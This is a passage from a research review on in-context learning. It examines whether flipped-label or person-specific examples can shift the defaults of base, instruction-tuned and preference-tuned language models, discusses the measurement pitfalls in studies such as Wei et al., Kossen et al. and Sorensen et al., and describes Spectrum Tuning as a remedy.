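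Accuracy can also hide an effect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples with random labels and found that scores based on the top answer fell by only 0 to 5 points. They concluded that the models hardly used the pairing of inputs and labels. Kossen and colleagues repeated the test on other models, none tuned with RLHF, and recorded probabilities at every number of examples that fitted in the prompt. When a model could do the task at all, random labels nearly always lowered its log-likelihood, sometimes with almost no change in accuracy.

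The choice of measure affects what counts as an override. When the examples had flipped labels, Wei, Lu and colleagues counted accuracy well below 50% as an override. Kossen and colleagues wanted models to become as certain of the flipped labels as of the normal ones. They concluded that examples do not fully overcome a default, although the models agreed with the flipped labels more often than chance. By the definition used here, such a model has reversed its default, though less firmly than Kossen and colleagues required.

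### Other explanations for the same result

Comparing a base model with a finished tuned model measures the combined effect of several training stages. Laubrock used a score called $d'$ to measure how well models separated AI texts from human ones. The score is 0 at chance and negative when a model tends to get them the wrong way round. For OLMo 2 7B, with textbook summaries and no examples in the prompt, $d'$ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during instruction tuning and ended at −0.44 after DPO and further reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only the first and last versions could easily have attributed the decline to preference tuning, although it happened earlier. With examples in the prompt, Laubrock tested only the base and final models, so the gap that remained between them after 16 examples can't be attributed to a particular stage.

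A result for one model may not hold for a larger model in the same family either. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimates how many continuations remain plausible while OLMo 2 models write a story. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced this number by 42% and DPO reduced it by about 21%, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the reductions were 15% and 26%. The names of training stages can also be misleading, since Karouzos and colleagues point out that instruction tuning for Olmo 3 Instruct started from the instruction-tuned reasoning model, so comparing the resulting model with the base model covers two rounds of training.

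The chat format is a separate problem because it can help or hurt a tuned model. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that three tuned models scored roughly 6 to 8% higher on tool use when the conversation so far was given as separate chat turns instead of inside one user message. *CLEVA* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not sensitive to whether examples came as plain text or as dialogue. In Laubrock's test on short chat messages, OLMo 2's $d'$ rose from −0.07 in the base model to +0.28 in the final model when both had the same plain prompt. The final model's $d'$ was only +0.03 with its own chat format, so most of the apparent effect of training depended on the format.

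Using the same plain prompt for every version avoids this, but it may put a tuned model at a disadvantage. Sorensen and colleagues therefore tried each tuned model with three formats and kept the best result. This favours the tuned models, so if one still did worse than its base model, a bad format is unlikely to be the reason.

Base models may not answer a bare question sensibly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes giving them three examples just to get stable answers. The researchers used one set of examples with lists and other formatting marks and another without, because models copy the layout of examples as well as their content. Answers obtained this way don't show a base model's default, in the sense of how it answers without examples.

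A written instruction can also contradict the examples. If a prompt asks for the sentiment of each review and then gives flipped labels, a model that answers "positive" for a favourable review has obeyed the instruction. Instruction tuning trains models to follow instructions, so the conflict may affect a tuned model more than its base model, whatever the effect of preference tuning. Wei, Lu and colleagues used prompts that listed only inputs and outputs. Kossen and colleagues also tried telling models that the labels were flipped, which helped when there were few examples but made no difference once there were enough of them. Running a test both without an instruction and with one that supports the examples would show how much the wording matters.

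Some experiments use too few examples to detect a change in behaviour. In Laubrock's authorship test, two labelled examples hardly helped, but 16 reliably improved $d'$ in 8 of 11 conditions on the short messages. Bigelow and colleagues found that behaviour typically changes slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, so a test that ends in the slow part will miss the change. However, the maximum prompt length limits how many examples a test can include. Sixteen textbook summaries did not fit into OLMo 2's 4,096 tokens. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, also left the last tenth of the available length unused because many models deteriorate near the end.

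Finally, the scoring program may discard answers it can't read. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that chat models tend to give wordy answers without examples, and that examples help partly by making the format consistent for automatic scoring. Suppose a tuned model gives a bare label for 60 of the 100 reviews and follows the flipped examples on 45 of them. For the other 40, it gives the default answer in a full sentence. If the program drops these 40, agreement with the examples is 45 out of 60, or 75%, which looks like a reversal. If it counts them, agreement is 45%.

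Reading probabilities directly avoids the parsing problem but creates a similar one. A model might assign "positive" three times the probability of "negative" even though the two words together have only 4% of the total. Laubrock excluded conditions from the main comparisons if the two answer words together had less than 30% of the probability.

### A design that isolates preference tuning

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, an experiment must give the same examples, questions and instructions, in the same format, to the checkpoints from immediately before and after that stage. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how cues in a prompt sway answers, ran the same items through each public checkpoint in its released chat format. It found the formats identical within each series, except for one extra starting token in one model.

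Comparing public checkpoints still doesn't separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its data. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls its comparisons between OLMo 2 checkpoints observational because they don't isolate the effect of any one training objective. Different data can even reverse the direction of an effect. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) examined how much a model's use of a supplied passage depended on whether the passage shared words with the question. Instruction tuning strengthened this dependence in all four models. DPO then weakened it in a small Llama model and strengthened it in a larger one, which had different preference data.

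A researcher who can train models can also, as a control, give one copy preference tuning and train another to imitate only the preferred answers. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) uses this control on an already tuned Qwen model that had to decide when a source was reliable enough to change its answer. After preference tuning with DPO, the model's decisions agreed with an ideal reasoner's 85% of the time, compared with only 50% after imitation, so exposure to good answers could not explain the result.

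Arora and colleagues also applied both kinds of training to the same base model, varying the amount of each. For each amount, they measured the effect of different numbers of examples. However, their models were small and trained from scratch on artificial sequences, and they applied DPO after pretraining without instruction tuning in between.

Testing the full range of example counts matters because the result at a single count can't distinguish a stronger default from a weaker response to examples. In the worked case of preference tuning, the log-odds that the shop owner's model gives a short reply fell from −0.41 to −3.41. If each example adds 0.5 to the log-odds, six examples bring the tuned model back to −0.41, or 40% short replies, and a seventh takes it just past even odds. A model that started at −0.41 and was unaffected by examples would also give 40% short replies after six, but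 its rate would stay at 40% as more were added.

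## Examples that reverse the meaning of labels

Experiments with flipped labels test preference tuning only indirectly, because models learn what words such as "positive" mean mainly in pretraining. Most of the evidence also comes from base models and models with only instruction tuning, so it tells us more about how far examples can shift a model from a strong default than about the effect of preference tuning.

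### Whether the labels matter at all

This line of work began with doubt about whether models use the labels in examples. Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered models' scores by at most 5 points. Five of their six models were base models, and the sixth had extra training in learning from examples. The researchers also tested labels that were always wrong, which is the same as flipping them when there are only two. On classification tasks, this lowered the score of GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 10%, but the model still did clearly better than with no examples.

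Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words, models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. They concluded that examples mainly show a model which answers are allowed, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer, and that the model pairs inputs with labels using what it learned in training. If examples did nothing else, flipped examples could never reverse a default, because the model would pick up the words "positive" and "negative" from them and ignore which inputs they were paired with.

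The part of this account that has held up well is that models take the list of allowed answers from the examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave four base models eight short descriptions of animals, each labelled with one of five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". Asked to label a description of a dog, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

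The claim that models ignore the pairing of inputs with labels has held up less well, because Kossen and colleagues found that random labels lowered log-likelihood. For the largest model they tested, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 base model, the average log-likelihood on film reviews fell by 0.51, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct label by 0.6 on every review.

Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the earlier study missed this. It measured only the top answer, and only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters. Some of its tasks may also have been so hard that the models were close to guessing, leaving little accuracy for bad labels to reduce. They also point to the fixed number of examples, because random labels do more harm as a prompt gets longer. That reason is weaker, since Min and colleagues varied the number in a follow-up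 and found that the harm stayed small. But they tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters, so model size may explain more of the disagreement.

Random labels also can't settle whether examples override a default, because they contain no rule to learn. Flipped labels contain a perfectly consistent one.

### Large models that reverse

Wei, Lu and colleagues tested that rule on six datasets with two labels each, including film reviews, financial news and hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per label, and each model answered 100 test items per dataset. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 100%, small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and seldom fell below 50%, while some large models' accuracy fell far below that level.

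| Model | Training | Accuracy with every example flipped | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Base | About 50% | Removal |
| PaLM | Base | As low as 31% | Reversal |
| Flan-PaLM | Instruction tuning | Never below chance | No reversal |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned, method not given | 22.5% | Reversal |

The strongest result came from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that scored 90.3% with normal labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. The second score means that it agreed with the flipped labels 77.5% of the time. The override was clear but incomplete, because reversing every answer would have lowered the score to 9.7%. The best PaLM result amounts to 69% agreement. Each average covers 600 test items, so neither agreement rate could plausibly come from guessing.

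Wei, Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a default emerges as models get larger. The evidence is good within the PaLM family, whose members had the same training data and differed only in size, but it is weaker across families. The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion parameters, yet the researchers counted every GPT-3 model as "small" because the models all behaved alike. Defining size by behaviour makes the conclusion partly circular, and the GPT-3 result suggests that something besides size also matters.

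The result shows that a tuned model can reverse the meaning of labels, but it is unclear whether that model, text-davinci-002, had preference tuning. Wei, Lu and colleagues list it under InstructGPT, a family that OpenAI introduced in a paper on training with human feedback, but they don't say how OpenAI trained this version. They also did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, because they could not tell whether the two families shared the same base models.

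Flan-PaLM allows a cleaner comparison because Google made it from PaLM by instruction tuning, without preference tuning. At all three sizes, from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its accuracy against the original labels did not fall below chance, even when every label in the examples was flipped.

Instruction tuning improved the model's ability to learn new pairings from examples. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM. The difference was largest among small models, where the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter base model. Yet the tuned model used this ability less when the labels were words with a meaning of their own.

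Wei, Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. Instruction tuning may make a model rely more on a label's meaning when it has one, or it may teach the model more about what labels mean. Both explanations are consistent with the training data, which use natural-language labels that match their inputs and so never include examples that contradict a label's ordinary meaning.

Resistance to examples can appear before any preference tuning. If a base model follows flipped labels but the finished assistant does not, instruction tuning may well be the cause.

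### Training a model to trust its examples

If instruction tuning made models resistant because the examples were never needed, then training on prompts where they are needed should undo that resistance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* tests this idea. The researchers trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing every label with an arbitrary symbol. A film review might be labelled with a number, a string of letters or an unrelated word. Each prompt had two to ten examples per label, and the model could find the right answer only by working out from them which symbol went with which kind of input.

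The next test used datasets that had appeared in neither round of tuning, with four examples per label. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM agreed with the flipped labels far less often than random guessing would, so it was still mostly giving the ordinary labels. Symbol tuning raised agreement with the flipped labels by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion and 34.0 in the 540-billion.

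These gains are large, but the starting point was so low that the average rose only to about chance. By the definitions used here, symbol tuning mostly turned resistance into removal. It produced reversal on some datasets, including one that involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The base PaLM models did no better on average, so symbol tuning restored roughly the performance lost in instruction tuning. PaLM had gone well past chance in the earlier paper, but with four times as many examples and on different tasks.

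The training prompts contained only meaningless labels, but what the models learned carried over to flipped labels, whose usual meaning had to be ignored. The training took only 1,000 to 4,000 steps, which suggests that instruction tuning had not removed the underlying ability.

After symbol tuning, the smallest model's average accuracy on tasks with ordinary labels and instructions fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, perhaps because it had learned to rely less on the usual meanings of labels, even where those meanings were correct. The larger models improved slightly on the same tasks. The study didn't test symbol tuning on preference-tuned models, so it isn't clear that the method would work as well on them. Symbol tuning also requires changing the model's weights, which most people who write prompts can't do.

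### A reversal that stays uncertain

When Kossen and colleagues added more flipped examples, accuracy rose above chance and then levelled off, and the models remained less certain than they were with normal labels. Models learned labels with no prior meaning, "A" and "B", more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones. We would expect this order if the default were what made flipped labels hard to learn.

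They measured certainty with entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one label and 0.69 when it splits its probability evenly between two. At the longest prompts the models could take, entropy on film reviews was higher with flipped labels than with normal ones by these amounts:

| LLaMa 2 base model | Extra entropy on film reviews (maximum 0.69) | Extra entropy on news topics (maximum 1.39) |
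|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 70 billion | 0.17 | 1.00 |

A difference of 0.48 is roughly that between giving an answer a probability of 95% and giving it 60%. On film reviews, most of this uncertainty disappeared in the largest model, which supports the view that size helps. On news articles, which have four possible topics, the uncertainty grew with size. Larger models are also more certain with normal labels, so their certainty can drop further when the labels are reversed. The table doesn't show whether the growth in uncertainty comes from this or from a stronger default.

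The same problem affects the comparison with instruction-tuned models. For the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model, the difference on film reviews was 0.39 in the base version and 0.48 in the instruction-tuned version. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, it was 0.23 in the base version and 0.16 in the tuned version. These results are much less consistent than the difference between PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

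Kossen and colleagues infer from the levelling off that more examples would not have closed the gap, and they describe the effect of pretraining as permanent. That goes beyond what they could test, because their prompts had no room for more examples. They also found that examples near the end of a prompt have more influence than earlier ones, so adding examples at the front may be an inefficient way to overcome a default.

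### A measure that could only be zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave up to eight examples with flipped labels to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. He reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. He concludes that examples cannot redefine labels in models of this size, which is the most pessimistic conclusion in this literature.

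The rate would have been zero whatever the models did. Let $y^*$ be the true label of an item, $\phi(y^*)$ the label that the flipped examples call for, and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. The semantic override rate is

$$P\big(\hat{y} = y^* \;\text{ and }\; \hat{y} = \phi(y^*)\big)$$

An answer counts only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. Flipping swaps "positive" and "negative", so no answer can match both. A model would therefore score zero whether it followed the flipped examples on every review or ignored them completely.

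The accuracy figures in the same study are still usable. On tasks with two labels, agreement with the examples is 100% minus accuracy. For short film-review sentences, this gives:

| Model | Agreement with flipped labels, no examples | After eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 10% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36% | 44% |
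| Mistral 7B Instruct | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B (tuned) | 10% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 1B (tuned) | 51% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B (tuned) | 6% | 18% |

The study's main text concentrates on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which agreed with the flipped labels about 52% of the time on two film-review datasets. This shows that the examples removed the model's default but hardly reversed it. The base version of the same model reached 63%, a modest reversal that contradicts the study's conclusion. Most of the other models moved towards the flipped labels without reaching 50%.

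Gemma 3 1B instead got better at giving the true labels when it saw flipped examples. Without any examples, it had been guessing. This is the effect Min and colleagues described, in which examples make the task clear and the model matches inputs to labels itself.

Eight examples were probably too few to show how often the larger models would agree with the flipped labels if given more. The Llama base model agreed with them 17% of the time after two examples, 34% after four and 63% after eight. The Instruct version agreed 24%, 31% and 53% of the time. Agreement showed no sign of levelling off in either model, and Wei, Lu and colleagues had used 32 examples in total.

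The two Llama models allow a rare comparison of a base model with its finished tuned version on flipped labels. They started with almost the same accuracy, so the tuned model was not simply better at the task. If the share of answers is treated as the probability of a single choice, eight flipped examples shifted the log-odds by about 2.8 in the base model and 2.3 in the tuned one. The difference was in the same direction on full-length film reviews, where the base model reached 59% agreement and the tuned model 52%. But the study doesn't report how much these results varied between sets of examples. The comparison also covers all of Meta's post-training, so it can't show whether preference tuning contributed.

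The wording of the prompt may also explain some of the difference. Every prompt began by telling the model that it was a sentiment classifier and asking it to "classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG". That instruction contradicts the flipped examples, and it probably reduced the tuned model's tendency to follow them more than the base model's.

The short sentences are a better test than the full-length reviews, because prompts containing full reviews may have been cut. The program shortened prompts to 2,048 tokens by removing text from the front, and eight complete reviews plus a ninth to classify could easily exceed that limit. In those cases, it would have removed the instruction first, then the earliest examples.

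### Results that resemble reversal

A model can also seem to reverse labels when it is only copying one. Liu gave six base models eight examples that were all labelled "cat" and then asked about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. The models were copying the only label they had seen, but a reversed rule would also produce a score near zero. A description of a cat can distinguish the two, because a model that was copying would answer "cat" and a model that had learned to swap the labels would answer "dog".

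Using the same number of examples for each label prevents a model from copying the more common one. Wei, Lu and colleagues did this, but Krishna Kumar drew examples at random. If the two labels are equally common, six or more of eight random examples will have the same label about 29% of the time. A model that copied the more common label in its prompt would be right on half of a balanced test set, so copying could explain some of the results near 50%.

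Liu also found that the prompt format affects copying in tuned models. When given plain text, instruction-tuned models copied a repeated label about as readily as base models did. Using Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's own chat format reduced its loss of accuracy to 18 points, though the format's effect differed between model families. The plain prompts in Krishna Kumar's study may therefore exaggerate how strongly example labels would influence the same models in a chat.

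A low score without examples can also be misleading. On Krishna Kumar's hate-speech dataset, the Llama 3.1 base model agreed with the flipped labels 65% of the time after eight examples, its best result on any two-label task. But it already agreed with them almost 60% of the time before seeing any examples, because it was bad at the task. Eight normal examples raised its accuracy to 75%, so the flipped examples did affect it, but they had no correct default to overcome.

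Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, report that base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters can all learn flipped labels. They measure how much adding examples raises a model's agreement with the flipped labels. A model that is good at the ordinary task starts with agreement far below chance, so a rise from 15% to 40% would be a gain of 25 points even though the model still followed its default most of the time. The improvements are good evidence that small models respond to flipped labels, but they don't show that examples remove the default, let alone reverse it.

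Tasks with more than two labels are a stricter test, because a model can't pass them just by avoiding the true answer. Krishna Kumar's news task had four topics, and the examples shifted each label by one, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business" and so on. After eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the true topic for 44% of articles, down from 76% without examples. It gave the shifted label for 21%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The examples had weakened the default, but the model hadn't learned the new rule. With two labels, the same weakening would have raised agreement with the examples towards 50%, which would have looked like partial success.

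### Longer prompts and larger tuned models

Newer models accept prompts long enough for hundreds of examples, which could show whether the levelling off that Kossen and colleagues saw is permanent. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, is the best-known study of such prompts and includes a test with flipped labels on financial news. Liu cites it as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases, but Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that labels in smaller models are hard to override even with hundreds of examples. Both summaries could be right if the effect depends on model size, as it did for PaLM.

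Bigelow and colleagues ran the same financial-news test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model came to use the flipped labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. This fits the idea that a model has seen overwhelming evidence for the ordinary meaning of "positive" and much less for any particular character.

Adding more examples to the prompt does not always seem to be enough for a model to learn reversed labels. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, used a task where the model reads a list of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. In the reversed version, the correct answer was "No" when they did and "Yes" when they did not. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had severe difficulty learning this from examples in the prompt. Updating its weights on the same kind of examples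 worked much better, so the examples contained enough information to learn the rule.

This test was harder than the one with film reviews because the model had to solve a small puzzle before it could reverse the answer, and because each example repeated a plain question to which the reversed answer was false. Bornschein and colleagues did not compare versions of the model from different training stages, so their results don't show whether tuning caused the difficulty.

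In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing large tuned models. They gave 16 examples to base and chat versions of Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, and flipped a growing share of the labels. In both versions, larger models followed the flipped labels more than smaller ones did. The effect was similar or somewhat stronger in the base models.

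This result is milder than Flan-PaLM's complete failure to follow flipped labels. It suggests that a large chat model can still follow them, although tuning may make it less likely to. Shi and colleagues describe the chat models only as instruction-tuned and test no version between the base model and the finished one, so the effect of preference tuning is again unknown.

They also offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of size. In a simplified network that learns from examples to predict a number, a small network can track only the most important features of the input, and a larger one tracks less important features too. Suppose that the smaller network tracks $r$ features, which already include everything useful, and the larger one tracks $r'$. If the prompt has $M$ examples whose labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the larger network's additional error is approximately

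$$\frac{(r' - r)(S + \sigma^2)}{M}$$

where $S$ measures the strength of the true signal. The extra features give the larger network more ways to be misled by bad labels, and longer prompts reduce the harm because the noise averages out.

This explains why large models are more sensitive to occasional wrong labels, but it fits complete reversal less well. When every label is flipped, the labels follow an exact rule, so adding more of them should strengthen the reversal instead of averaging it away. A large model that reverses its answers has probably learned that rule rather than been distracted by noise.

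Published flipped-label tests don't seem to include the current frontier assistants. The closest recent work, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), tests models that read both images and text, with up to 235 billion parameters and up to 32 examples per prompt. It balances the labels wherever possible, which guards against the copying that Liu found. However, its examples are counterfactual cases rather than ordinary cases with swapped labels, so a model can follow them without giving any word a new meaning.

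## Examples that show how a particular person or group answers

A model has learned how film reviews are normally labelled, but not how a particular stranger will answer a survey or word an email. It has to start with a prediction based on people in general and revise it using the examples. Experiments with such examples are also more directly relevant to preference tuning than experiments with flipped labels.

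### Drawing out an ability and moving a prior

Sorensen and colleagues contrast steerability with capability elicitation, which is the use of examples to draw out an ability the model already has. They point out that tuning has made capability elicitation largely unnecessary, since tuned models can now do better without examples than base models do with them.

Steerability is more demanding because the model should give some probability to many kinds of respondent before it sees the first example. Each answer should shift its predictions by about as much as the evidence warrants, so that one conservative answer makes further conservative answers more likely but not certain. A model that initially gives nearly all its probability to one kind of answer will do badly at this, even if it is otherwise capable.

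To measure the difference, Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks follow one person, such as a viewer rating films on Netflix, a rater judging which comments are hateful, or a citizen voting on proposals in an online town hall. Others consist of interchangeable texts, such as haiku, or of random draws, such as flips of a biased coin, where the model must infer the bias from the flips so far. Every task consists of an optional description followed by a series of outputs, each with its input if it has one.

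The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They call the tuned versions "instruction-tuned", but these models had been through all of their developers' post-training. For each task, they averaged each model's scores across the different numbers of examples in the prompt.

Each tuned model was tested with three prompt formats. Llama did best with the same plain text that the base models received. Gemma and Qwen did best with chat turns and a long instruction explaining that the examples all came from the same, possibly random, process.

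### Small losses in accuracy

Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, made no significant difference in 33, and raised accuracy in 7. Sorensen and colleagues report 76 comparisons, but these counts add up to 75, which is also the number of comparisons in their likelihood results for the same kind of task. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, a task close to what preference tuning trains.

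They ran the same test on eight question sets that measure general ability, including school and university subjects, common sense and film-review sentiment. Tuning raised accuracy in 8 of the 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. They conclude that tuned models can still use examples to draw out an ability but are worse than untuned models at using them to match a new source.

The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second. Tuning teaches models a lot about questions with one right answer, so a tuned model could use the examples less and still score higher. Results on the general tasks show that the tuned models had not become worse overall, but not that the examples helped as much as before.

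The count of 35 also doesn't measure the size of the losses. Sorensen and colleagues report full figures for five multiple-choice tasks that they set aside for testing. On the task based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, tuning lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for Gemma, 0.5 for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. Across all five tasks and three models, accuracy fell nine times and rose six times, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Most of the clear losses must therefore be in the rest of the collection.

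### How much of the likelihood result is overconfidence

The likelihood results look far worse. On tasks with a small set of possible answers, such as multiple choice, tuning raised the loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it raised the loss in 11 comparisons, lowered it in 3 and made no significant difference in 11. On tasks with free-text answers, it raised the loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

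Part of this may be due to overconfidence, which raises loss sharply. Two of the five test tasks show how much overconfidence matters. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Task and model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Loss, base → tuned | Calibration gap in points, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, Gemma | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 | 1.5 → 22.3 |
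| World Values Survey, Llama | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 | 1.2 → 2.4 |
| Chatbot preferences, Gemma | 38.0% → 44.6% | 1.62 → 4.94 | 4.1 → 19.4 |
| Chatbot preferences, Llama | 36.0% → 39.5% | 1.76 → 1.77 | 7.5 → 4.9 |

Tuned Gemma became better at guessing which chatbot answer a person would prefer, yet its loss tripled. On the World Values Survey, Llama's accuracy fell slightly more than Gemma's, but Llama's loss barely rose. Gemma's loss on that survey was 4.10, worse than the 2.30 a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over ten options. A model that had merely failed to learn from the examples wouldn't do that badly. Gemma must have given very low probabilities to answers that people often chose.

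On these tasks, most of the rise in loss for Gemma and Qwen comes from overconfidence. The tuned Llama model, however, was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five tasks. This may be because of how Meta trained it, or because it was given a plain prompt while the other two tuned models used a chat format.

It's harder to tell for free text, where there is no accuracy to compare. On one task, predicting a chatbot's next reply from up to five earlier ones, tuned Gemma's loss was 259, against 125 for the base model. If a model has strong preferences about wording, its loss rises at every word where the real text differs, even if it has correctly picked up the tone and length from the examples. Softening all of the model's probabilities by a constant factor and recalculating the loss would give some idea of how much of the higher loss is due to confidence alone. Sorensen and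 colleagues did vary temperature, the setting that does this, but to study the variety of generated text.

Overconfidence still matters to someone who wants varied output. If a person agrees with 70% of statements of a certain kind, a model that always answers "agree" is as accurate as possible on individual questions, but its answers as a whole misrepresent how often the person agrees.

### Which kind of training is responsible

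None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference tuning, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest testing the training stages separately. They offer several possible causes, including defaults too strong for the examples to override and too much training on questions with one right answer. Either could arise in instruction tuning, preference tuning or later reinforcement learning.

The prompts were limited to 1,024 tokens, which left room for 21 earlier answers in the World Values Survey task and 25 judgements about numbers, but only two opinions in a task based on a deliberation among UK residents. Tuned models might have caught up if given more examples. All three models are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

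In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested training methods one at a time. They used questions about everyday decisions whose two possible answers reflect opposing cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. They trained models to favour one side, then asked them to answer new questions from the other side. They made this request through a written instruction rather than examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of examples.

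One of their models was GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that had already gone through post-training. They applied DPO to it with several values of $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At every value, the trained side became the default on nearly all questions. With $\beta$ at 2, the model could still follow instructions to take either side on more than 80% of questions, but with $\beta$ at 0.05, this fell below 25%.

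Two versions of a model can therefore appear to have the same default but differ greatly in how easily a prompt can change it. The defaults may still have differed in strength, because Dierking and colleagues counted only which answer was more probable. A model that gives the trained side 95% counts the same as one that gives it 99.99%, although reversing the second takes a much larger shift in log-odds.

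Supervised training had an even larger effect. Llama 3.1 initially followed both instructions on 88% of questions. After three passes through example answers that all took one side, it did so on 0.9%. Supervised training, like preference tuning, can evidently make a default hard to change.

The 0.9% figure overstates the loss because it comes from a choice between two printed options. Dierking and colleagues also had the same model answer in its own words and used another model to rate the text. These answers still leaned towards the requested side. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with that side, the rating for requests that went against the training fell from 6.28 to 5.12.

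The model had also become bad at recognising which option expressed which view, with its success rate falling from 76% to 11%. Dierking and colleagues then trained it to identify the option that matched a described view, without asking it to adopt any view. It went back to following both instructions on 95% of questions, while the trained side remained its default on 90%. A model can thus have a strong default and still be able to depart from it. However, the recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice with similar prompts.

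This training was far more one-sided than a developer's would be. Each model saw a few hundred questions, and in the main runs the same kind of answer was always preferred. Each setting was run only once. The experiment shows that DPO can reduce steerability when it pushes a model strongly enough toward one kind of answer, but not that ordinary preference tuning does so.

### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call Spectrum Tuning. Like symbol tuning, it trains a model on prompts where the examples carry information that the model needs. It starts from a base model and repeats these steps:

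1. Pick a task, such as one viewer's film ratings, and take its description $z$ and a set of inputs and answers from the same source.
2. Shuffle the pairs, so that their order carries no information.
3. Write them out as one text, with the description first and a marker at the end of each answer. In a random 20% of cases, leave the description out.
4. Have the model predict the whole text, but count only the answers and their end markers. If there is no description, don't count the first answer either, because the model has nothing to base it on.
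5. Update the weights and move on to the next task, going through the data only once.

For a text with a description and $n$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p\big(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j\big)$$

The first term has no examples before it, so to keep it low across many viewers, the model has to spread its probability over ratings in the proportions in which viewers give them. The later terms reward it for adjusting those proportions to the particular viewer. If 70% of viewers with a given history like a film, the average loss is lowest when the model assigns "like" a probability of exactly 70%, so the training discourages both overconfidence and underconfidence. Preference tuning doesn't train the model to match these proportions, because it rewards the better answer regardless of how often people would give the other one.

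The researchers tested the new models on tasks from sources kept out of training. On multiple-choice tasks, the new models had lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was higher in 3, lower in 2 and statistically the same in 10. On free-text tasks, they matched their base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in 4 and worse in 1. Their calibration gap was below 5 points in 14 of the 15 multiple-choice comparisons, whereas tuned Gemma and Qwen had gaps of 11 to 27 points.

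Sorensen and colleagues also tested variants of Spectrum Tuning. The next table shows the results, averaged over the three models and the multiple-choice test tasks and scaled so that the standard version equals 1.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Base model, no further training | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Finished tuned model, no further training | 2.62 | 0.98 |
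| Spectrum Tuning from the finished tuned model | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Same format, but only general-ability questions | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Same data, but counting only the first answer | 1.03 | 1.00 |

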